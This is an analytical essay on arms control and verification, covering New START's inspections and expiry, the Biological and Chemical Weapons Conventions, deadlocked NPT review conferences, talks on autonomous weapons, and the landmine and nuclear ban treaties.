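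Satellites can count missile silos, bombers on an airfield and submarines in port, but they can't see how many warheads a missile carries. The two governments therefore gave each other data on their missiles and bombers twice a year, with an identification number for each, and sent a notice when one moved or changed status. Each side could also carry out up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile, their hosts opened its nose cone, and the inspectors counted the warheads, which were covered to hide their design. The negotiators even agreed that inspectors could bring flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026), which draws on interviews with four arms control experts.

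A few random inspections a year are likely to expose any breach large enough to matter. Suppose a government declares 400 missiles with one warhead each and secretly puts extra warheads on 40 of them. An inspector who picks a missile at random has a 10% chance of finding a breach. Ten such inspections a year give about a 65% chance of at least one discovery (1 − 0.9¹⁰), rising to 88% over two years. A government that cheated on only two missiles would have about a 5% chance of being caught each year, but a few extra warheads would be of no use against a rival with 1,550 warheads.

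### Why both sides could accept inspectors

In 1946 the Soviet Union had reason to fear that foreign inspectors would show American bombers where to strike. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in a 2020 article that arms control is rare because monitoring close enough to catch cheating often makes a country easier to attack.

New START inspections revealed little information of that kind. Satellites had already located the silos, and neither side had to reveal where its submarines were at sea. Because those submarines could survive an attack and strike back, a government that broke the treaty couldn't expect to disarm the other. The other side could also respond by loading its own stored warheads. This made the commitment problem much smaller than it had been in 1946.

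Rough equality helped with the distribution conflict. Equal limits were an obvious point to settle on, and each side gave up the same kinds of things at about the same time, an approach Zaidi and Dafoe thought might have worked in 1946. Equal limits didn't require identical forces. In September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 warheads on 540 missiles and bombers, and the United States declared 1,420 on 659.

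The treaty left out the weapons that were hardest to count. Russia has many more short-range nuclear weapons than the United States, and it keeps most of their warheads in storage. The aircraft and missiles that would carry them can also carry ordinary explosives, so the number of launchers is a poor guide to the number of nuclear warheads. No treaty between the two countries has limited warheads in storage.

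### How the treaty ended

Both governments suspended the inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed them before the treaty ended six years later. The United States tried to restart them in the second half of 2022, but Russia refused. In February 2023, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. He promised to respect the limits, but Russia stopped sharing data, and the United States then withheld its own.

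Russia seems to have mostly kept that promise. The US State Department found no large breach, though it thought Russia may have gone slightly over the warhead limit for parts of 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. American officials based this assessment on satellites and other intelligence. NTI notes that without inspections, they couldn't confirm Russia's compliance for three years in a row.

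The limits held for those years partly because both countries had planned their new missiles, submarines and bombers assuming that neither would exceed them. As with the climate pledges, good compliance partly reflects how easy the limits were to keep. It does not show that inspections were unnecessary, because knowledge from earlier visits goes out of date slowly.

New START allowed only one five-year extension, and Putin and President Biden used it in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for one more year, without verification. According to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, President Trump told a reporter that the offer sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied. American and Russian officials reportedly discussed an informal six-month arrangement in the treaty's last days. New START expired on 5 February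 2026. That left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which sets no numerical limits, as the main nuclear treaty binding both countries.

Accepting Putin's offer would barely have constrained the United States, which could not have put many more warheads on its missiles within a year anyway. But some experts see no value in limits that nobody can verify, and the American government objected more to what New START left out. It preferred a different treaty to keeping this one, which is legitimate, but so far it has neither the old limits nor a new treaty.

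### Weapons bought for safety

A government that feels unsafe may buy weapons purely to protect itself. Its rival can't be sure of that and buys more too, so both end up poorer and no safer. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. Robert Jervis added in 1978 that the dilemma is mildest when defence is easier than attack and governments can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. It is hard to tell whether nuclear missiles are defensive or offensive, because the same missile can be used to deter an attack or to start one.

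Losing inspections worsens the dilemma even if nobody builds more weapons. Michael Elliott, who represented the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START talks, told CFR that intelligence estimates will become less precise and commanders will probably ask for more weapons. Suppose analysts estimate the Russian force at 1,500 to 1,600 warheads with inspections and 1,200 to 1,900 without them. The midpoint is 1,550 in both cases, but without inspections a commander who plans for the worst has to plan for 300 more warheads.

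Both countries have warheads in storage that they could mount on existing missiles and bombers. The Federation of American Scientists estimates how many each could add.

| Extra deployed warheads | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | up to about 400 | about 400 |
| Submarine missiles | 400–500 realistically | 200–300 |
| Bombers | up to about 800 | hundreds |

If both countries added as many warheads as they could, their deployed arsenals would nearly double, but the federation thinks this is highly unlikely. Bombers could be loaded within days or weeks, but reloading submarines would take many months because each has to return to port. Filling every missile would also make it harder to fire only one or two warheads. Gradual increases seem more likely. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team in the New START talks, warned senators that Russia could pull ahead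 if the United States started a race to add warheads.

### Three rivals and no fair number

These limits never applied to China. The US Defense Department estimates that China has a little over 600 warheads, nearly three times as many as in 2020, and expects it to have 1,000 by 2030. American planners now worry about having to fight Russia and China at the same time.

Suppose the United States wants as many warheads as Russia and China have together, and Russia wants as many as the United States. If *A*, *R* and *C* are the American, Russian and Chinese totals, the American aim requires *A* = *R* + *C* and the Russian aim requires *R* = *A*. Both equations can hold only if *C* is zero. The table shows what happens if China has 1,000 warheads and all of them count.

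| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,550 | 1,550 | 1,000 |
| The United States matches both rivals together | 2,550 | 1,550 | 1,000 |
| Russia matches the United States | 2,550 | 2,550 | 1,000 |
| The United States matches both again | 3,550 | 2,550 | 1,000 |

Each round adds 1,000 warheads on each side, although both governments want only safety. After the first American increase, the United States has 1,000 more than Russia and 1,550 more than China. Washington would call that parity with two enemies, but Moscow and Beijing would each see an opponent with a large lead. China would then have a reason to build more, which would make every later increase bigger.

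No simple ceiling solves this. A limit of 1,550 warheads for each of the three countries would let China more than double its arsenal and leave the United States facing 3,100 Russian and Chinese warheads. Under a lower limit, China would have to accept permanent inferiority. Russia has a similar complaint about America's allies, and said in 2023 that future talks would have to include Britain and France, which have about 500 warheads between them.

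The race in the table depends on a government needing to match its rivals. A government that wants only to survive an attack and retaliate needs only enough weapons to do that, even if the other side has several times as many. China relied on a few hundred warheads for decades. But the United States also plans to strike an enemy's missiles before launch, so each new Chinese silo adds a target.

In an interview with CFR, the former Pentagon official Austin Long favours a modest increase in American warheads to cover the growing number of targets in China. Vaynman replies that Russia and China would then increase theirs, leaving the United States no better off. Her reply is strongest against a large increase. The United States reported 1,419 deployed warheads in March 2023, so it could add about 130 without passing the old limit. Russia has said it would no longer feel bound by that limit if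 the United States exceeded it.

### What the three governments want

American officials want an agreement that covers what New START left out. Thomas DiNanno, the undersecretary of state for arms control, called Russia's lead in short-range weapons an "intolerable disadvantage" and said a deal should address all Russian nuclear weapons as well as China's build-up. Secretary of State Marco Rubio considered an agreement without China impossible (Sobhan 2026, *New START*). Trump has been less consistent, telling the *New York Times* in January that China should be part of a treaty but also that he would make a deal with Russia alone.

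Russia wants a broader improvement in relations before it returns to arms control, and it has promised to respect the old limits for as long as the United States does. China said in February that the United States and Russia should make cuts first because their arsenals were far larger than its own.

These positions have changed little since. In October Trump said the United States was negotiating on nuclear weapons with both countries, according to *Трамп* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. But in December Daryl Kimball found in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the United States was still not negotiating with either.

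The three presidents met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. Their joint declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, and nuclear weapons come last, after UN reform, oil products and the International Criminal Court. The presidents reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no limits or timetable. Kimball calls this useful but far too little, because the three countries have been discussing nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010 without any result on arms control.

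Perhaps more encouragingly, the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping's statement for the meeting left out China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before it joins any talks. But one omission is weak evidence of a new policy. That same morning, Trump told Fox News that China had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons if it stopped its build-up. He said people "only need about ten", but that deep cuts were hard for him to make.

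Even if the three governments agreed on numbers, verification would be another obstacle. The Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that they would admit one another's inspectors soon. It suggests that they could cooperate on satellite monitoring instead, such as counting launchers and following bombers. That might be enough to verify a simple limit on launchers, but it would not show how many warheads are on a missile or in a bunker. The treaty the American government wants would therefore need closer inspection than New START, and Russia won't accept even the old inspections.

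### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, lets members keep germs and toxins only for peaceful or protective uses, in types and quantities that suit those uses. Richard Guthrie, whose reports on the convention include CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026), points out that this wording also covers germs that nobody has discovered yet. But because the ban depends on purpose, inspectors who find a culture of anthrax have to work out what it is for before they can tell whether it is legal.

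The Biological Weapons Convention gave rivals no right to inspect one another. Its members can consult one another about a suspected breach or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official documents. It went on to employ tens of thousands of people in a secret programme that prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the work in Sverdlovsk had been for weapons.

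The Soviet government clearly acted in bad faith, breaking the ban while the United States, which had ended its own germ weapons programme in 1969, complied. But some people in the Soviet programme didn't know the Americans were complying. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were also breaking the ban until he toured their facilities in December 1991. He found no sign of a weapons programme and emigrated to the United States the next year. Earlier visits might not have changed Soviet policy, but they could have removed one of its justifications.

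### The protocol that the United States rejected

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol on compliance in 1995. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Toth, had produced a compromise text of 218 pages. Governments would declare certain laboratories and factories, inspectors would visit a sample of them, and members could request an investigation of a suspicious site. Supporters hoped these measures would make any government considering cheating less sure that it could hide the work, though they didn't expect to catch every violation.

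On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said no changes could make it work. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, his government also opposed the idea of a legally binding protocol, which shocked many delegates. Mahley (2001) explained in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* that the United States thought the visits would find little and could do harm. Inspectors might learn commercial secrets or details of American defences against germ weapons. They would also spend most of their time in countries with large biotechnology industries, which were the least likely to be cheating.

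Critics complained that the Americans were calling the protocol both too weak and too intrusive, but both objections can be true if visits reveal a lot about honest laboratories and very little about dishonest ones. A better criticism is that a weak system might still be worth having. Two weeks earlier, at the congressional hearing where Mahley testified (*The Biological Weapons Convention*, 2001), the former ambassador James Leonard argued that even an imperfect protocol would make the United States safer.

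The talks might have failed even without the American rejection. They ran by consensus, and Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, argues that some participants wanted to weaken the convention. Russia proposed fixed quantities of germs that a facility could hold without suspicion, which would have protected a weapons laboratory that stayed below them. It also wanted to bar evidence from defectors, although a defector had exposed the Soviet programme. Iran, India, Pakistan and China led a push to make exporters justify any refusal to sell biological equipment, and many developing countries wanted guaranteed technical aid.

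Kenneth Ward later became the American ambassador to the organisation that oversees the ban on chemical weapons, and his account is close to his government's view. His guesses about motives are hard to check, especially for China and Iran, as he partly concedes. But the proposals he describes were real, and some conflicted with the aim of catching cheats. To that extent, the talks failed because governments had conflicting interests.

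### Why germs are harder to check

Mahley said that thousands, possibly tens of thousands, of sites in the United States alone could be relevant to the convention, and that their number and location kept changing. Almost any sizeable biological facility could do some weapons work. If 10,000 sites were open to inspection and inspectors visited 100 at random each year, they would have a 1% chance each year of reaching a single site that was secretly making weapons.

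Even inspectors who reached the right building might not recognise a weapons programme. A fermenter that makes vaccines can also grow germs for weapons, and a laboratory can destroy a culture before inspectors arrive and grow another from a few cells. Germs multiply, so a government doesn't need the large stocks that make missiles and chemical weapons easy to spot.

Inspections would also raise false alarms. Suppose inspectors visit all 10,000 sites, five of which are illegal, and recognise 90% of the illegal sites but wrongly suspect 2% of the legal ones. They would raise about 204 alarms, of which only four or five would be correct. Investigating each innocent company could expose its production methods and damage its reputation. Missile inspectors who find an extra warhead don't face the same difficulty, because it has no innocent explanation.

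Defensive research makes purpose even harder to judge. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a small germ factory from commercial parts and planned to make a more dangerous strain of anthrax to test a vaccine. American officials considered this work defensive and legal. A foreign inspector who found the same equipment could have concluded that the work was offensive, which is an example of the security dilemma.

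These difficulties apply more to a small programme than to a large one. The Soviet programme had dozens of sites, and British and American experts who toured four of them in January 1991 left convinced that they had seen work on weapons. In Iraq in 1995, UN inspectors found that the government had imported tons of material for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq then admitted making germ weapons. Iraq had accepted the inspectors' powers only after losing a war. Even so, their success suggests that Mahley was too pessimistic about finding a programme big enough to supply an army, though his doubts were more justified for a few people working in one room.

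### Chemical weapons as a test

Dual use and trade secrets alone are not enough to defeat inspection. Companies use many of the ingredients of chemical weapons to make plastics, pesticides and medicines, and they guard their processes carefully. Yet inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, visit ordinary chemical plants in many countries every year. Companies can limit what inspectors see as long as they find another way to show that they are complying. The American chemical industry supported the treaty.

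Mahley thought the difference was that companies make the most important ingredients in a limited number of plants, which need recognisable equipment to handle toxic and corrosive materials. Governments can list these plants, and an unlisted one is suspicious in itself. An army also needs tons of a chemical agent, so a militarily useful stock is hard to hide.

| | Long-range nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
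|---|---|---|---|
| A breach large enough for war | Dozens of warheads | Tons of agent | Possibly a small culture that can be grown later |
| Peaceful use of the same items | None for the warheads | Common for the ingredients | Common for germs and equipment |
| Places to watch | Known bases | Plants with recognisable features | Thousands of sites or more in one country |
| What inspectors look for | The number of warheads | Chemicals and quantities | The purpose of the work |

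The convention's record fits this explanation. Its members destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 70,000 tons, under international inspection, and the United States finished the last of them in July 2023. The system has done much worse with hidden and small quantities. Russia announced in 2017 that it had destroyed its whole stockpile, but in 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a tiny amount of Novichok, a nerve agent that Soviet scientists had developed. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it.

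Syria shows that inspectors can also be right to suspect a government of cheating and still be unable to stop it. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tons of chemicals. Inspectors soon doubted that its declaration was complete, and investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin and chlorine again. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the main investigation in 2017.

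The treaty also lets any member demand a surprise inspection of any site in another member's territory. No member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Governments may have feared demands in return, or the embarrassment of finding nothing. The same power in a germ treaty might have been just as hard to use.

Dual use and trade secrets make inspection harder but not impossible. Biological weapons are harder to inspect for than chemical ones mainly because a dangerous programme can be small and look like thousands of innocent ones. The comparison is imperfect, because the governments that negotiated the chemical weapons treaty also wanted strong verification from the start, while Russia and others resisted it for biological weapons.

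### Five days left in Geneva

In 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, putting verification back on the agenda for the first time since 2001. The group is due to report to a conference in 2027. By the end of the group's August 2026 session, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft text, either formally or in informal meetings, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

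The group is further from a result than that figure suggests. Governments aren't bound by the paragraphs they have agreed to until they accept the whole report, and the hardest disputes are in the remaining text. The 1990s argument over exports continues. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes one camp that wants easier access to biological materials and technology, and another that insists on the right to refuse risky sales. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States has questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification.

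Even full agreement would not produce an inspection system. In February, delegates accepted that the 2027 conference should create another group to discuss compliance and verification, but they couldn't agree on what it should cover. The United States wanted it to focus on the ban on weapons and the duty to destroy them. Many others wanted a wider scope, and some of them hoped to include the convention's promise of scientific cooperation.

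The working group, which decides by consensus, is due to hold its last session from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference, warned in August that the whole process "risks imploding" without a deal.

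## Talks that one state can stop: nuclear non-proliferation and autonomous weapons

Most other multilateral disarmament talks use the same consensus rule as the talks on biological weapons, and it led to two more disappointing results in 2026. In May, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, ended their regular review without an agreed document for the third time in a row. In November, nearly 100 governments asked for talks on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, but the outcome was much vaguer.

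Because consensus requires only that nobody objects, a government can let through a text that it would never have voted for.

### Why states accept the rule

If a majority outvotes the states that own a weapon, those states can stay out of the treaty and keep the weapon. They might not even attend talks where others could outvote them.

A strict treaty that some governments refuse to join can reduce a danger less than a weak treaty that every government accepts. Suppose the weak treaty would remove 20% of the danger, while the strict one would directly remove all of the danger that comes from its members and none of the rest. The strict treaty's direct effect is then larger only if its members account for over 20% of the danger. If they account for 5%, the treaty could still do more by changing how outsiders behave. For example, if outsiders cut their share by a fifth because the treaty had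 made the weapon disreputable, the total reduction would be 24%.

Requiring consensus gives the most bargaining power to the government that minds failure least. If 127 states would rather have a weak text than none, and one state is content with none, the 127 will keep making concessions until the text is barely better for them than no text. The objector doesn't have to offer anything in return. Its position is weaker if the others can credibly threaten to make a treaty elsewhere.

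Consensus can still produce binding rules when the states able to build a weapon have little to lose by banning it. In 1995 governments used it to ban laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had deployed them widely. Few generals thought they needed such lasers, and the United States, Russia and China all later joined the ban.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and has about 190 members. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China had each exploded a nuclear device before 1967, so the treaty recognises them as nuclear-weapon states. They promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. In exchange they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology. Of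 the other four nuclear-armed states, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

Members meet roughly every five years to review how well they are keeping this bargain. The conference rules allow a two-thirds vote on matters of substance, but members have never used one to adopt a final document. They keep to the custom of consensus because a review that the nuclear-weapon states had voted against would put little pressure on those states.

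The last three conferences all ended in deadlock.

| Year | Main issue | Who objected |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | A conference on ridding the Middle East of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction | The United States, with Britain and Canada |
| 2022 | References to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which Russian troops had occupied | Russia |
| 2026 | A sentence about Iran, and the omission of criticism of attacks on its nuclear sites | Iran and the United States, each to the other's wording |

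The 2015 dispute went back to 1995, when members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to extend it indefinitely. Arab governments accepted this partly in return for a promise to work towards a Middle East zone free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. In 2015 Egypt and others wanted a fixed date for a conference on the zone, whether or not Israel had agreed to the agenda. By objecting, the United States protected Israel, which wasn't a member of the treaty.

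### Paragraph 15

The 2026 conference met in New York for four weeks. On the first day, the United States led a long protest against Iran's nomination as one of 35 vice-presidents, a largely ceremonial job. By the end, delegates had an eight-page draft whose fifteenth paragraph contained the words "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons."

Iran had already promised this by joining the treaty, but any member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The word "never" would therefore have bound Iran more strictly than any other member. An earlier draft had also condemned the American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites that were under IAEA inspection, but that passage had been removed.

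Anonymous diplomats told the Arms Control Association, for *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), that the American delegation insisted on language faulting Iran, and that Iran rejected it and also objected to the missing passage. Many other governments, including Western ones, wanted the document to express concern about the IAEA board's finding that Iran had broken its inspection agreement.

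The conference's president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, announced on 22 May that consensus was impossible, without ever putting the draft to the members. "No one blocked consensus because I realized there was not consensus," he said, adding that he wanted to stay neutral. As a result, no delegation had to object in public. Everyone could see that Russia had stopped the document in 2022, but for 2026 outsiders mostly have to rely on anonymous accounts from diplomats.

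Mark Goodman argued in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2026) that all three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue, and that future ones should not focus on such issues even if they can't ignore them. He is right about the pattern, but removing the sentence on Iran might not have saved the 2026 document. Viet called it "a very important reason" for the impasse and said that other sections were in difficulty too. The fight about Iran also drew attention away from the nuclear-weapon states' own record on disarmament, a few months after New START expired.

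The United States and Iran each seem to have preferred no document to the other's version, so their dispute was mostly a conflict of interest. Most of the other members wanted a document but could not adopt one without those two.

### What a missing document damages

The treaty still operates without a final document. Its members have the same legal duties as before, and it has no end date. IAEA inspectors work in more than 180 countries under separate agreements that a failed conference doesn't affect. Failure was also common before the last three conferences, and only four of the eleven review conferences (1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010) have ended with an agreed final document.

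Even an agreed document may change little. In 2000 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including all five nuclear-weapon states, accepted thirteen steps towards disarmament. These included preserving the treaty that limited American and Russian missile defences, and bringing a ban on nuclear tests into force. The United States left the missile defence treaty two years later, and the test ban is still not in force.

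Viet was more pessimistic. He had warned beforehand that the treaty could lose its credibility if the talks failed again, and afterwards he called the third failure "disastrous for this regime". He had an obvious interest in persuading delegates to agree, but his warning is plausible. States without nuclear weapons gave up the option of acquiring them in return for progress on disarmament. If they conclude that they won't get that progress, they have less reason to accept stricter inspections, many of which are voluntary, or to punish a member that cheats.

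Such damage would be slow and hard to measure, and so far it has not shown up in the number of nuclear-armed states. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 or 20 of them by 1975, and today there are nine. The treaty is not the only reason, because many governments never wanted the bomb and others relied on an ally's. But only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the treaty.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

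Autonomous weapons, which campaigners call killer robots, identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, such as the one on blinding lasers. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus.

In 2013 the members agreed to hold informal expert meetings on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal expert group took over in 2017. In 2023 the members told this group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This allowed the experts to draft the contents of an agreement without deciding whether it would be binding.

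The Dutch chair kept revising a single draft, the "rolling text", and support for it grew. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the number was more than 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript of its chair's remarks to a preparatory meeting.

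The unanimity was somewhat misleading. Magnus Løvold, a campaigner for a treaty who reported from Geneva, considers the report heavily watered down. His *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes Americans and Russians gradually weakening the text. Both countries could accept a description of possible rules because it left open whether anyone would have to follow them. The review conference in November had to address that question.

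On 22 October, 50 states, led by Ireland and including France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico, called for a strict mandate to negotiate. They proposed 25 days of talks in 2027, with a draft protocol ready by the end of that year. Russia, the United States and Israel were among those resisting a timetable, according to a *Guardian* report described in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

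The United States prefers voluntary norms and wants each government to impose its own controls under the existing laws of war. Russia argues that those laws already cover autonomous weapons. Supporters of a treaty reply that governments wrote those laws for human decisions, and that a machine choosing its own targets raises questions they don't answer. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) names seven states behind the push for a binding protocol: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. By the middle of the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

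### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The review conference opened on Monday 16 November 2026, and Russia began by blocking the agenda. Early in the week a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. The talks then ran through Friday night behind closed doors. Løvold's account shows how the main sentence shrank.

| When | What the members would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
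| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to spell out existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument presumed to become a protocol, then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

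Almost every change after Friday afternoon was a concession by the majority. At two in the morning, Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by 3:30. Delegates in the corridors said the head of the Russian delegation had claimed that he had no instructions from Moscow allowing him to agree to negotiations of any kind. They suspected him of using this claim to win concessions, a tactic described in Putnam's account of two-level games.

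The final mandate gives the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. Members will then decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. That decision also requires consensus, so the governments that objected in November can object again.

Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the talks, called the result a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Thöni said that the drafting should clarify which weapons the laws of war already forbid and which governments can regulate (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

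Switzerland has a point, since drafting an instrument goes a little further than listing its possible elements. But by the end of 2028 governments will have discussed autonomous weapons for fifteen years without deciding whether they want a treaty.

It is hard to call this a coordination failure, because nothing in the American or Russian position suggests that either would accept binding limits if the other did.

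### How the nuclear-armed states voted

Votes in the UN General Assembly are a useful check on these positions, because no state can block a resolution there. In November 2023 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Computer Weekly lists the 13 governments that opposed it or abstained, five of which have nuclear weapons.

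| First Committee, 2023 | In favour | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed states | 4 (United States, Britain, France, Pakistan) | 2 (Russia, India) | 3 (China, Israel, North Korea) |
| All others that voted | 160 | 3 | 5 |

Fewer than half of the nuclear-armed states voted in favour, compared with about 95% of the others. The difference probably has more to do with military power than with nuclear weapons themselves, since most nuclear-armed states also have large programmes for drones and military AI.

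But they don't act as a bloc. France joined the call for a strict mandate in October 2026, and Pakistan has wanted a ban for over a decade. China has said since 2018 that it supports banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that the ban might cover very few weapons.

The large majorities also exaggerate support for a treaty. The 2023 resolution expressed concern and requested a report, which committed states to little, and the United States voted for it while opposing a binding treaty. In 2025 the members voted 156 to 5 to ask for work on the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). This time the United States voted against, as did Russia. In autumn 2026, 163 states voted in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support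 UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Only 98 states were then counted as open to a binding agreement in the Geneva talks, although the convention under which those talks are held has fewer members than the UN.

A government may also vote against a resolution because it does not want other states to write the rule, even if it shares the aim. In 2025 the First Committee called for human control over nuclear weapon systems by 115 votes to 8. Transcend's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* reports that the United States and other nuclear-armed states were among the eight. Yet Washington and Beijing had agreed a year earlier that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

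### Landmines: a treaty without the objectors

Governments have gone outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to make a treaty before. In May 1996 its members agreed by consensus on new limits for landmines that fell far short of a ban. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every government that wanted a full ban to come back and sign one within fourteen months. The negotiators met in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for more time and an exception for Korea, and withdrew when the others refused. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa.

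Most countries eventually joined the mine ban treaty. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, while states outside the treaty hold fewer than 50 million, according to estimates by Landmine Monitor, the campaign's yearly survey. Russia, China, India, Pakistan and the United States stayed out, but the members accounted for a large part of the problem, so by the earlier arithmetic a strict treaty among willing states was a good choice.

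Some evidence suggests that the treaty also influenced countries that haven't joined it. The number of countries making antipersonnel mines fell from more than 50 to about a dozen, and the open trade in them almost stopped. In the United States, President Obama limited the use of these mines to the Korean peninsula in 2014, President Trump lifted that limit in 2020, and President Biden restored it in 2022 and then sent mines to Ukraine in 2024. The treaty doesn't account for all American restraint, since the United States had already stopped exporting the mines in 1992. But it's hard to explain why a country outside the ban would repeatedly adopt most of its terms if the ban had no influence.

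Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013. They were back above 6,000 in 2024, after years of war in Syria, Myanmar and Ukraine. Russia has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine since 2022.

The Russian invasion also led Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, to leave the mine ban treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. Around 160 members remain, about four-fifths of the world's states. Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations, which several members said the treaty did not allow. The five that left had complied for years, but they wanted mines because Russia was dangerous and had never given up its own. The treaty works less well for members that might have to fight a state that refused to join.

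### The ban that no nuclear-armed state has joined

Supporters of nuclear disarmament tried the same approach twenty years after Oslo. Frustrated with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they used a majority vote in the General Assembly to start talks on a complete ban. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part. On 7 July 2017 the conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) by 122 votes to 1, with one abstention. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to attend, cast the only vote against. The treaty took effect in January 2021, and 74 states had joined by late 2025.

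Members of the nuclear ban treaty own no nuclear weapons, and nearly all of them had already agreed not to acquire any under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The ban can therefore reduce the danger only by influencing states outside it. There is little sign of that influence in the arsenals of the nine nuclear-armed states, all of which are modernising their weapons. No NATO member has joined the ban. The number of warheads in the world is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired ones.

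Supporters answer that stigma takes time to build and that the ban influences voters, banks and allies before it influences generals. Some pension funds and banks have stopped investing in companies that make nuclear weapons. Opposition from nuclear-armed states is also some evidence that they expected the treaty to cause them political trouble, though not that they expected to disarm. The Associated Press reported that in October 2020, as the treaty neared the 50 ratifications it needed to take effect, the United States wrote to governments that had joined and urged them to withdraw.

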